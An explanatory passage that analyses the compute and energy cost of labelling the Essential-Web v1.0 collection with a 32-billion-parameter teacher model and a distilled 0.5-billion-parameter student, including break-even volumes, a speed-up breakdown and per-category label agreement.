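*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), by the company Essential AI, covers 23.6 billion documents. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled 104.6 million of them in 12 categories, and a distilled 0.5-billion-parameter model labelled the whole collection in about 90,000 GPU-hours on AMD's MI300X. At that chip's rated 750 watts, the distilled model's run used at most 67,500 kWh. The Qwen model labelled 1.40 documents a second on each GPU, so it would have needed about 4.7 million GPU-hours to label the whole collection.

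Labelling the teacher's sample alone took at least 20,800 GPU-hours at that speed. The real figure is higher because the developers later added categories and ran the teacher over the sample again. Without the second run, the break-even volume is about 107 million documents, or 0.5% of the collection, plus about 5,000 documents for every GPU-hour spent training the student. The developers also found that training on 12 billion tokens gave similar agreement to training on the 82 billion they used. At the collection's average length, 12 billion tokens is about 12 million documents, which the teacher could have labelled in roughly 2,400 GPU-hours.

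The student was 50 times faster than the teacher, but its size explains only part of this. The developers measured each change separately:

| Change to the set-up | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Model with 0.5 instead of 32 billion parameters | 3.6 times |
| Average answer of 51 instead of 791 tokens | 10 times |
| No instructions in the prompt | 1.4 times |

The student was about 50 times faster than the teacher, but most of that gain came from shorter answers, which would also make the teacher faster. With short answers and no instructions, the 32-billion-parameter model handled 6.3 documents a second, and the student was about 11 times faster than that. A fair break-even calculation uses the teacher that consumes the least energy while still giving acceptable labels, because comparing against a teacher that writes long answers makes distillation look better than it is.

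On a random sample, the student's average agreement with two stronger LLMs was 0.71, close to the teacher's 0.74 (on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The differences were much larger in some categories. For spotting errors left over from extracting text from web pages, agreement was 0.74 for the teacher and 0.27 for the student, while for depth of reasoning it was 0.67 for the teacher and 0.87 for the student. A user who needs the extraction-error labels would have to get them from the teacher and use the teacher's energy per document.
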